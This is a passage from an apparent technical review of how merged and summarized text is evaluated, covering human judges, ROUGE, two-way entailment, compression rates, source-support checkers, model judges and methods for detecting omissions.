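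These F1 scores also depend on how common omissions are. GPT-5, which produced the study's labels, marked 48.6% of the source sentences about hospital stays as omissions, compared with 11.4% of the sentences in the conversations. Two people marking sentences at random at those rates would get F1 scores of about 0.49 and 0.11. The score of 0.72 may therefore reflect closer agreement than the 0.85. The clinicians in *OmitEHR* also had a harder task, because the systems had already removed the sentences that were obviously unimportant or covered.

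Judges of a union only have to decide whether the information is there. The clinicians in *OmitEHR* judged this more consistently than whether missing information mattered. Agreement should be even higher on sentence unions, because two news sentences are shorter and less technical than hospital notes.

### A mostly correct summary can pass as correct

Judges can agree with each other without applying the rule they were given. Many tests of faithfulness count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is faithful, but record one human verdict for the whole text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) investigated whether those verdicts follow the rule.

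They used four collections of summaries with human verdicts and had five language models judge each sentence separately. They then scored each summary in two ways, by taking the lowest of its sentence verdicts and by taking their average. If one sentence in three is bad, the lowest verdict gives the summary a 0, as the strict rule requires, while the average gives it 0.67. If people apply the strict rule, the lowest verdict should match theirs better.

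In two of the collections, the average of a model's verdicts matched people's verdicts better than the lowest did, for all five models. For example, in one of these collections, the verdicts of Qwen3-32B, the largest model, had a correlation of 0.47 with people's verdicts when averaged and 0.39 when only the lowest counted. In the other two collections, the average did better for three of the five models.

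The models' errors were too rare to explain this pattern. If a model wrongly gives one sentence a 0, the lowest verdict drops to 0 while the average barely moves, so frequent errors would also make averaging look better. Zhang and colleagues checked the error rates by having a person label 492 sentences.

A reviewer also looked for mistakes by people, checking sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had accepted as faithful. The reviewer found that 61 of these 78 sentences were unsupported. Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the accepted summaries contained such a sentence. Some of the unsupported text was website boilerplate rather than a false claim, especially in one collection whose summaries are known to contain it.

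So a judge who gives one verdict on a long merge may let many correct sentences make up for a wrong one, as the overall score did for T5. Asking for a verdict on each sentence helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that people also accepted sentences in which one of several claims was unsupported.

### When a model helps the judge

Many scoring mistakes come from misreading. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied how people judge whether a cited passage supports a sentence in a model's answer. Some judges overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of the passage. Others accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, possibly because they already believed it.

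A model can direct a judge's attention to likely omissions. Bedi and colleagues tested this in 75 reviews of medical summaries. Without help, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When the model highlighted source sentences that were probably missing from the summary, clinicians found 60.3% themselves, and clinicians and the model together found 79.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from the model's flags rather than from more careful reading. The reviews took no longer. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary.

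Judges who see a model's suggestions risk adopting its mistakes along with its correct labels. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, people and GPT-4o labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support. Their labels matched for 56% of the sentences when people worked from scratch, and for 72% when people could see GPT-4o's label first. People worked from scratch on 22 search topics and saw GPT-4o's labels on 14 others, so the topics may account for part of the difference.

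Judges who saw GPT-4o's label were apparently still willing to overrule it when they thought it was badly wrong. GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none in 6.3% of the labels made with the model's label in view, compared with 5.9% of those made from scratch. Most of the additional agreement was on borderline cases, where a suggestion has more influence and it is hardest to say who is right.

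Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 of the disputed sentences without seeing either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o on about half of them and with the original human judge on about a third, which suggests that GPT-4o's label was often the better one. But this is one person's judgment, and it matched neither side well. Kappa with GPT-4o was below 0.3 in both conditions.

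In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two collections of news summaries that already had human verdicts. Each model gave a reason and marked the suspect words. Two of the researchers then used all of this information to review 141 summaries on which the models and the original verdict did not all agree. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 87.8% of the summaries in one collection and 83% in the other.

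When both models contradicted the original verdict, the reviewers usually sided with the models. Their published percentages show that they did so in 43 of 44 cases where the models had flagged a hallucination that the original judges had not, but in only 27 of 40 where the models had found nothing wrong with a summary that the judges had rejected.

This difference has two possible explanations. The models may have found real errors that the original judges missed, which would fit the evidence from Zhang and colleagues. Reviewers can easily check a marked phrase, but they have nothing specific to check when a model finds no error. Alternatively, the models' output may have swayed the reviewers, since a plausible reason for marking a phrase is persuasive and someone looking for a fault in that phrase is likely to find one. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and markings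 can influence reviewers, and their design can't separate that influence from real help.

Crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that their labels moved toward a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, and noted that experts might resist more. Whether a source supports a statement is usually less ambiguous, but borderline cases are common enough that a model's suggestions could shift those labels too.

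A researcher could measure the influence directly by giving judges some suggestions known to be wrong and counting how many they accept. An easier precaution is to have judges record their own verdict before they see the model's, and then let them revise it. The model has helped if a judge adds an omission and can point to the missing information in the source, but a change the judge can't support this way was probably caused by the suggestion.

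## Automatic measures of support and content match

Judging merges by hand is slow, and a team improving a model may want new scores after every change. Programs can produce scores in minutes by comparing the output with a reference or with the sources. A quick way to test such a score is to compute it for the source sentences pasted together and for the longer sentence alone, neither of which involves any merging.

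In *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation*, Hirsch and colleagues themselves rated two shortcuts on 50 examples. Pasting the sentences together averaged 1.6 out of 4 for redundancy, where 4 means no repetition, and keeping only the longer sentence averaged 2.3 for coverage. A good automatic measure should also give both shortcuts poor scores.

### Shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores from 2004 that count the words or phrases an output shares with a reference. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Its usual form is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 100%.

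The table applies it to the supermarket fire, with the 25-word union by Hirsch and colleagues as the reference.

| Merged text | Words | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both source sentences pasted together | 32 | 25 | 88 |
| The longer source sentence alone | 20 | 19 | 84 |
| A correct union that ends "where fire crews and investigators remain" | 21 | 18 | 78 |
| The wrong attachment, in which the fire destroys part of the High Street | 21 | 18 | 78 |

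Both shortcuts score higher than the correct union, which loses points for writing "part" instead of "section" and "remain" instead of "are still on the scene". The false report about the street gets the same score as the correct union because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. Versions of ROUGE that count longer phrases are more sensitive to order, but they penalize rewording even more.

### Entailment in both directions

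Hirsch and colleagues therefore added a test of meaning. They used DeBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to recognize entailment, to estimate the probability that the output entails the reference and the probability that the reference entails the output. An output passes if both are above 0.5. If the reference is correct, the first probability checks coverage and the second checks faithfulness.

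The longer fire sentence fails this test because it does not entail the supermarket's name or address. The pasted sentences pass because they have the same content as the reference. Like the definition of a union, the test can't detect repetition or measure how much is missing.

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) applies the idea to single facts, which turns the result into a percentage. A model judge checks each fact in the reference against the whole generated hospital summary, and each generated fact against the whole reference. The judge must reject a fact unless the other text supports every meaningful part of it. The procedure does not pair facts one to one, so two generated facts that repeat each other can both match the same reference fact, and repetition still does not lower the score.

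### The compression rate

To catch pasted sentences, Hirsch and colleagues measured how much shorter the output was than its sources. Their compression rate is

1 − (|union| − |long|) / |short|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of content words in the merged text, the longer source sentence and the shorter one. In the fire example, the longer sentence has 10 content words, the shorter one has 8 and the union has 14. The union therefore needed only four more words than the longer sentence, and its compression rate is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Half of the shorter sentence was redundant.

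The pasted sentences have 18 content words, which gives 1 − 8/8 = 0. The longer sentence alone gives 1 − 0/8 = 1. The unions in the collection averaged 0.61. Either 0 or 1 can be right, because some pairs of sentences overlap more than others. Hirsch and colleagues therefore subtracted the reference's rate from the output's. On the fire pair, this gives −50 percentage points for the pasted sentences, +50 for the longer sentence, and 0 for an output as long as the reference.

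However, deleting any word raises the rate, whether the word stated a fact or repeated one. The redundant fire union, which says both that the fire badly damaged the supermarket and that it destroyed a large part of the store, has 16 content words and a rate of 0.25. Deleting "badly", "damaged" and "store" removes the repetition and raises the rate to 0.625. Deleting "Waitrose", "High" and "Street" instead also raises it to 0.625, but loses the supermarket's name and street and keeps the repetition.

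Even the correct result of that edit is 12.5 points above the reference, only because "remain" is shorter than "still on the scene". A small difference in compression therefore means little for a single sentence. The measure is most useful after another check shows that nothing is missing. If an output passes the entailment test but compresses much less than the reference, it is repetitive or at least wordy.

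### The automatic scores of 2023

Hirsch and colleagues calculated all three measures for the models that people had also rated.

| Model | Coverage, rated by people (1 to 4) | Overall, rated by people (1 to 4) | ROUGE-1 | Passed two-way entailment | Compression compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 3.2 | 3.6 | 89.9 | 86% | +9 points |
| GPT-3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 85.4 | 96% | −9 points |
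| T5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 85.9 | 73% | +27 points |

PRIMERA had the best ROUGE score and GPT-3 the best entailment score. Part of PRIMERA's ROUGE lead probably comes from its wording. Hirsch and colleagues trained PRIMERA and T5 on unions written by the same group of workers who wrote the references, and used ROUGE-1 to choose the best version of each model. GPT-3 received only instructions and examples in its prompt, so it had less chance to learn the workers' style.

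The entailment and compression scores rank the three models in the same order as people's coverage ratings. T5 left out the most and compressed the most. With only three models, though, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

Of the automatic measures, ROUGE-1 correlated best with people's overall ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.38. Ignoring ties, this means that ROUGE-1 and the human ratings agreed on which of two outputs was better about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps somewhat in comparing versions of a model during development, which is how Hirsch and colleagues recommend using these measures, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular merge is correct.

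The entailment scores were also far too high. PRIMERA's unions passed the entailment check 86% of the time, but people found only about 30% of them free of faults. Repetition explains little of this gap, since PRIMERA scored 3.8 out of 4 for redundancy, where a higher score means less repetition. Unless people were much too strict, the entailment model missed many small omissions and errors.

### Checkers that use the sources

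Any score based on a reference inherits the reference's mistakes. Checkers that compare the output with its sources avoid this problem, but most of them measure only faithfulness. Finding what the output left out requires starting from the sources and checking whether their content appears in the output.

Early checkers used entailment models trained on pairs of sentences, and these models did badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) got better results by splitting the document and the summary into sentences, scoring every pair and combining the scores. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 74.4%, about five points above earlier methods. Guessing gets 50%. *WiCE* (2023) improved entailment models' results by also splitting each claim into smaller facts.

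Comparing sentences in pairs works poorly when the evidence is spread across several sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of the claim "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998". The source sentence is "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and only the previous sentence identifies "it", so the entailment model did not recognize the claim as supported. Adding more context often exceeded the model's input limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model often performed poorly on claims that drew on several parts of the context, as merged sentences usually do.

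*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to create training examples with realistic errors, along with claims that a checker could verify only by combining several sentences. A small model trained on these examples was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a detector that also explains its verdicts. It takes one document and one claim and decides whether a reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write explanations for the training examples, then discarded examples with a wrong verdict or an unhelpful explanation. They then trained the detector further, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

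FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100 on 12 collections of claims, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 80.7 for MiniCheck and 75.6 for the older detector AlignScore. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, but checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. On HoVer, a collection of claims that require several steps of reasoning, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.9 and MiniCheck scored 74.9. Si and colleagues used corrected versions of these collections because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

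### How a correct merge can fail a support check

A detector such as FaithLens takes one document at a time, but a merge has at least two sources, so the scores have to be combined. A common method is to score each output sentence against each document separately, keep the sentence's highest score, and average these scores over all sentences. The reasoning is that a sentence needs only one document to support it.

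Taking the highest support score from any single source works for sentences that come from one document but fails for sentences that combine two. The first fire source does not mention Waitrose or the High Street, and the second does not mention the fire crews, so neither supports the whole union. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the union's highest score is 0, even though the sources together support every word.

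| Merged text | Best single source | Both sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct union, checked as one sentence | 0% | 100% |
| Correct union, checked as five units | 40% | 100% |
| Both source sentences pasted together | 100% | 100% |
| The longer source sentence alone | 100% | 100% |

The maximum therefore gives both shortcuts a full score and the correct union a score of zero. A team that used it to improve a model would train the model not to merge texts.

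Dividing the union into smaller units helps only partly, because three of the five units still need both sources. Only the first source says that the fire destroyed a large section of the building and that crews and investigators are there, and only the second says that the building is a supermarket. The other two units, that the supermarket is a Waitrose and that it is in Wellington's High Street, come from the second source.

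Vaguer units, such as "a fire has destroyed part of a store" and "fire crews are at the scene", would all pass, but checking them misses false connections between facts. In the hormone therapy sentence that Barzilay and McKeown's program produced, one source supports "the government halted a study" and the other supports "research found a risk of dementia", but the claim that connects them is false. The judge's instructions in *LOOMSUM* therefore include a separate score for the connection when a claim combines figures from a table with statements from the text.

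*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the maximum score. On eight collections of long summaries with human verdicts, GPT-4o achieved a balanced accuracy of 63.3% with this method and 64.1% when it received all the documents at once. Both results are poor and nearly equal, but document order doesn't affect the maximum. When GPT-4o received all the documents at once, reordering them changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points.

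Wan and colleagues explain the maximum with a summary of five sentences, each perfectly faithful to a different one of five documents. Each document supports only 20% of the summary, but the maximum correctly gives the summary 100%. The example assumes that no sentence combines information from two documents, although merging is meant to produce such sentences.

The two collections of multi-document news summaries gave opposite results, which the averages over eight collections hide. On Multi-News, where one article usually covers most of the summary, the maximum did better than checking everything at once (60.0% against 52.2%). On DiverseSumm, whose summaries had to combine information from ten articles, it did worse (53.0% against 57.4%). This pattern would be expected if the maximum rejects correctly merged sentences, but it is weak evidence because the Multi-News result comes from 90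 summaries, and GPT-4o also reached 60.0% on them when given all the articles with the most relevant one first.

The simplest remedy is to check a sentence against all its sources together. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) does this for answers with citations by joining all the passages a statement cites before testing entailment. It counts a citation as irrelevant only if the passage can't support the statement alone and removing it doesn't change whether the others support the statement. Both fire sources would count as relevant to the union, because removing either one would leave the union only partly supported.

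*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still keeps the best passage for each claim, but the passages range in length from one sixteenth of the document to all of it. Combining both sources into one document therefore puts all the evidence in the largest passage.

Tests of research reports use different rules to decide whether sources support a claim. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) accepts a sentence if its cited sources together support all its claims. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores a claim separately against each cited source, with 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The sentence combining both sources in the fire example would score 0 against each, while a sentence copied from one source would score 1 against that source. *CompareDR* (2026) allows sources to support a claim jointly but instructs the judge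 not to fill in missing premises.

That instruction matters because joining the sources makes it easier to accept a false combination. Every word of the dementia sentence appears somewhere in the joined text. A sensible compromise is to check each source separately first, then check only the failures against all the sources together. Document order would then not affect most sentences, and the few that pass only the joint check are the ones to examine for wrong attachments. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) records the information needed for this, since its judge marks claims that several documents support together but none supports alone.

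### How well model judges agree with people

A model judge needs no special training and can answer any question about a merge, including ones about coverage and repetition. Researchers usually justify using a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a high agreement rate can be misleading, as it was for the clinicians in *OmitEHR*.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of a different task, shows how misleading a high agreement rate can be. GPT-5 agreed with people on 122 of 130 yes-or-no verdicts, or 93.8%. People had answered yes 122 times, so a program that always answered yes would have agreed just as often. GPT-5 caught only one of the eight negative cases, and its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only slightly more often, on 96.2% of verdicts, but it caught six of the eight negative cases and had a kappa of 0.69. Most sentences in a good merge are faithful,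 so anyone testing an automatic judge of merges should measure how many of the unfaithful ones it catches.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) avoided this problem in a test on meeting summaries. The judge had labelled about 79% of the facts as supported, so the researchers chose a more even mix for people to check. Two people labelled 741 items. The judge's kappa with them was 0.76 and 0.71 on whether a summary contained a fact, about as high as their agreement with each other. Its kappa with them on faithfulness was 0.62 and 0.57, lower than their agreement with each other.

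A judge and a person sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels of factual correctness. When prompted to assess faithfulness, judges often flagged answers that people had labelled correct. GPT-5.4 did this most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. Agreement generally improved when judges were prompted to assess factual correctness instead, but longer prompts did not consistently improve it.

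A merge should be judged on faithfulness to its sources, so an unsupported detail such as "an electrical fire" is an error even if it is true. Human labels are a fair test of an automatic judge only if the labelers applied the same rule.

A lenient judge can also agree with people more often than a strict one, because people tend to accept a summary in which most sentences are faithful, as Zhang and colleagues found. When the judges were checked sentence by sentence, the best of the five in that study, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

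### Changing the prompt

A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. They gave each judge two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and used each instruction twice. Verdicts sometimes change even when the instruction stays the same, so Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted this inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

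Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. It was still the largest when they reduced the ratings to two categories, so the number of options can't be the only cause. A vague criterion such as coherence may leave more room for the prompt to influence the answer. If so, questions about single facts should give steadier results than a rating of a whole merge. The study did not test this directly, because its factual questions covered general knowledge and came without sources.

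A smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), found that rewording the prompt can change which of two texts a judge prefers. It gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts, repeating each 20 times. The answer a judge usually preferred changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs.

A judge's detection of omissions may be especially sensitive to the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had a judge look for known errors in chains of reasoning written by a model, not in merged texts. The share of omissions that the judge found varied by 59 percentage points between prompts, while its detection of contradictions and hallucinations stayed high under two of them. A plausible explanation, which would also apply to merges, is that contradictions and hallucinations appear in the text, whereas the judge may look for missing content only if the prompt says what should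 be there.

Researchers can at least use human labels to choose the judge's prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 model outputs by hand and revised the prompt until the judge's verdicts matched the labels more closely. It then compared several judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on these outputs and on another 108 not used in the revision, and chose Kimi K3 for its balance of agreement and cost. The separate outputs matter because a prompt can fit the examples used to write it and still fail on new ones.

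### Judging their own output

A model that scores its own merge may favor it. A simple precaution is to exclude each model's verdicts on its own output, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) did when five models wrote and judged summaries. Summaries by people won 70% to 95% of the comparisons with each model, similar to the 66% to 90% when crowd workers judged. All the judges rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, although several models equalled or slightly beat people on coherence and conciseness. The judges evidently had no general preference for text written by models. However, this precaution does not remove any preference for text by other models from the same company.

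### When a judge mistakes a report for an error

Judges can also agree with each other but measure the wrong thing. In a June 2026 preprint, Carson Rodrigues reported that the hallucination rate of AI agents working in a team rose from 49.2% to 65.8% when every agent received all the others' messages. The preprint attributed the increase to errors spreading between agents. The revised version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws that explanation.

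In the main experiment, three agents planned a trip, but the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination. The judge had to flag any statement that contradicted the facts, so it could flag a sentence in which an agent correctly pointed out a teammate's mistake, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Agents that receive more messages have more mistakes to point out, so sharing messages raised the score even if no agent accepted the wrong destination.

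The June experiment had not saved the agents' full outputs, so Rodrigues rescored 1,832 outputs from a later experiment. In that experiment, the rate measured by the original judge had risen from 28.9% to 55.4% when agents shared all their messages. For each of six facts, three new judges from different companies classified whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, gave the correct value or did not mention the fact. Sharing messages raised the rate by 20 percentage points when any mention of a wrong value counted, but lowered it by a statistically insignificant 2 points when only the agent's own assertions counted. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had received the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and one gave the correct destination.

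Sharing messages may still spread errors. No person has yet checked the new labels, and later runs gave mixed results. One of 12 combinations of judge and prompt showed a small increase in false assertions. In a new set of trials, false assertions fell by 5 points when two judges had to agree on the label, but rose by 1.6 points when either judge's label was enough. The evidence against the original judge is stronger, because the rise in mentions was much larger and appeared with all three new judges.

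A judge can make the same mistake with merges. The sentence "One report says that five people died, the other says six" is faithful to both sources, but a judge that flags every statement incompatible with the true number would count it as a hallucination. The judge's instructions should distinguish what a merge asserts from what it attributes to a source.

### What the two shortcuts reveal

The table uses the supermarket fire example again. Both shortcuts get full marks on both support checks, and a more accurate detector would not change that, because pasted and copied sentences are faithful. Together, two-way entailment and the compression rate detect both shortcuts, but they need a reference.

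| Measure | Both sentences pasted together | Longer sentence alone | What the measure misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 88 | 84 | Gives full credit for the right words in the wrong places, and marks down correct rewording |
| Two-way entailment with the reference | Pass | Fail | Repetition, and the size of an omission |
| Compression rate minus the reference's | −50 points | +50 points | Whether the deleted words stated facts or repeated them |
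| Support by the best single source | 100% | 100% | Omissions and repetition; also rejects correct sentences that combine sources |
| Support by all sources together | 100% | 100% | Omissions and repetition |
| Model judge with separate questions about coverage, faithfulness and redundancy | Low for redundancy, if the judge is reliable | Low for coverage, if the judge is reliable | Varies with the judge and the prompt |

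## Detecting what was left out

Support checks miss omissions because they only test whether the sources support what the output says. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the information in the sources and test whether the output includes it. Unless the task was to combine everything in the sources, the checker also has to know which information the output needed.

### Noticing that text is missing

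Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions, yet the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71 out of 100. F1 falls both when a model overlooks a missing line and when it lists a line that is still there.

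In tests by Fu and colleagues, language models found added text much more easily than deleted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99 at finding lines about Harry Potter inserted into poems, but scored 74, 30 and 33, respectively, at identifying lines deleted from poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models look up relevant parts of their input, because a deleted line leaves no position to look up. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", the average score rose from 67 to 83 for Claude, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. Someone checking a merge can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

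A later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, nearly solved two of the three parts. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rebuild published experiments, reports that it scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code changes it scored 23 with one prompt and 45 with another. It found at least 93% of the missing lines of code, but listed 13 or 26 lines per example, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing on average. The first run broke down on long inputs, so these scores come from a second run in smaller batches and are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

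Merges are harder to check than these documents, because a merge rewords its sources and the checker has no complete version to compare it with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in notes of medical consultations. They took complete notes and removed, added or changed one fact in each. A model judge then checked each note against the transcript of the consultation. They tried eight versions of the judge, which all used the same GPT model but differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and how many times it answered.

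The judges scored a faulty note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an addition or a change, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, so guessing would get 50%. The judges had to answer without reasoning first. When one of them was allowed to reason, it improved from 57% to 67% on omissions, but it also got better at detecting additions and changes, so the gap remained.

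People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

One remedy is to ask a judge about each fact separately instead of asking "Is anything missing?" A model first lists the facts in the sources without seeing the output, and the judge then decides whether the output contains each one. For the supermarket fire, one question would be "Does the text say that investigators are at the scene?"

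In Fox and colleagues' version, a model listed about 39 facts from each transcript. A second step removed weak or repeated facts and graded the rest by importance, and a judge then looked for each remaining fact in the note. The program flagged the note if any critical fact was missing.

They also tested a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. An automatic search for better prompts produced this instruction, but it worked well only when the model had room to reason. The table compares both methods with two simpler ones on 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete notes.

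| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| About 62 facts, all of them required | 99.0% | 98.7% | $0.030 |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Separate steps, with only critical facts required | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

Even the better methods miss most omissions. The most expensive one at least identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt produces only a score, so a person still has to find the omission.

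Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored the faulty note lower 57% of the time. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for a verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing fact hardly changed the score. At the same false-alarm rate, Fox and colleagues detected 7.6% of the omissions with a cutoff on the average and 20.6% with the rule about critical facts. Anyone checking a merge should therefore look at which units are missing as well as the coverage percentage.

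When a note had stated a fact twice and lost only one of the statements, the separate steps caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. This kind of loss can matter in a medical record, because a doctor may look under only one heading, but a union should drop the repeated statement. Without these 57 notes, the detection rates would be about 31% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt.

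If the sources for a union double in length and overlap as much as before, a checker has twice as many facts to look for in a text twice as long, so checking them one at a time takes about four times as much reading. Checking several facts in one call reduces the rereading. Grouping repeated facts first reduces the number of checks, but careless grouping can hide an omission. For example, if "Harvey" and "Francis Harvey" count as the same fact, the check will miss that the merge lost the first name.

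Unlike a union test, checking a clinical note for omissions requires judging which facts are important. In the second row of the table, a checker that required all 62 facts flagged nearly every note. Importance is also hard to grade consistently. Two models that graded the same details without written criteria agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair, grading a larger set with written criteria, reached 0.66.

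### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (November 2026) uses summaries of hospital stays that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use to determine what is important, rather than asking a model. Its data cover 5,000 stays at one academic hospital, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per stay. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary of that stay and labelled 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would include or at least touch on.

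To check a new summary, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by predicted importance and keeps the top 100. A model judge tests whether the summary covers each one, and the system flags any that are missing.

The system reads far less text through a large model than a judge that has to rate every sentence.

| Model used as the judge | Time per summary | Cost per summary | Cost if the judge also rates every sentence's importance |
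|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 17.7 seconds | $0.03 | 5.6 times as much |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 seconds | $0.13 | 6.7 times as much |

Rating every sentence also took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. Labelling the training data was a one-time cost of $678.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. The study uses AUROC, which here is the chance that a sentence that belongs in the summary ranks above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. On 750 stays held out of training, the system scored 0.828 and GPT-5-mini, rating importance directly, scored 0.806. But the correct answers in this test were labels from GPT-5-mini, of the same kind that the system was trained to predict. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and the system 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance.

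The system had a larger lead when only directly included sentences counted as important. After retraining for this narrower definition, it scored 0.886 against GPT-5-mini's 0.749 on the automatic labels, and 0.846 against 0.691 on the clinicians' labels. The difference on the clinicians' labels was not statistically significant by this measure, but it was by another.

In the blinded review described earlier, clinicians confirmed more of this system's flags than of those from the pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated importance. In 146 of the 179 cases where at least one clinician rejected a flag from this system, the reason was that the information was unimportant. Misjudging importance therefore still causes more false alarms than failing to recognize that the summary already includes the information.

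The review could not show how many omissions the system missed, because clinicians did not read whole records to look for them. The system probably misses many. On average, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those labelled as included or related, and the system misses an omission if the information appears only in sentences outside the top 100. The judge also counts a sentence as covered if the summary reflects it but leaves out a value, a date or a method. It can therefore fail to flag a missing dose, which would be an omission in a union.

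A detector trained on past summaries can also learn their oversights. If clinicians have habitually left out patients' social circumstances, the system learns that these are unimportant and will not flag their absence. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) found that AI scribes, which are programs that write notes of consultations, most often omitted psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms reported by patients. A detector trained on clinicians' habits could therefore miss some of the information that AI scribes most often leave out.

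Clinicians' own notes are incomplete. Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 clinician-written notes they examined from two public collections. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) reports that the AI summary of a simulated patient record had a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not omit important information.

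### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) tests for an omission by changing the fact in the source and measuring whether a language model then assigns the same summary a lower probability, rather than by looking for the fact in the summary. For example, if a source says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools are doing well, the test changes this to "nearly two thirds". A summary that says "nearly three quarters" should become less likely, while one that says only "a large share" should hardly be affected.

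A language model generates text one token at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let X be the source, S the summary, and s₁ to s_T its T tokens. The average log-likelihood of the summary is

L(S | X) = (1/T) × [log p(s₁ | X) + log p(s₂ | X, s₁) + … + log p(s_T | X, s₁, …, s_T−1)].

If X′ is the source with the changed fact, then

omission score = L(S | X′) − L(S | X).

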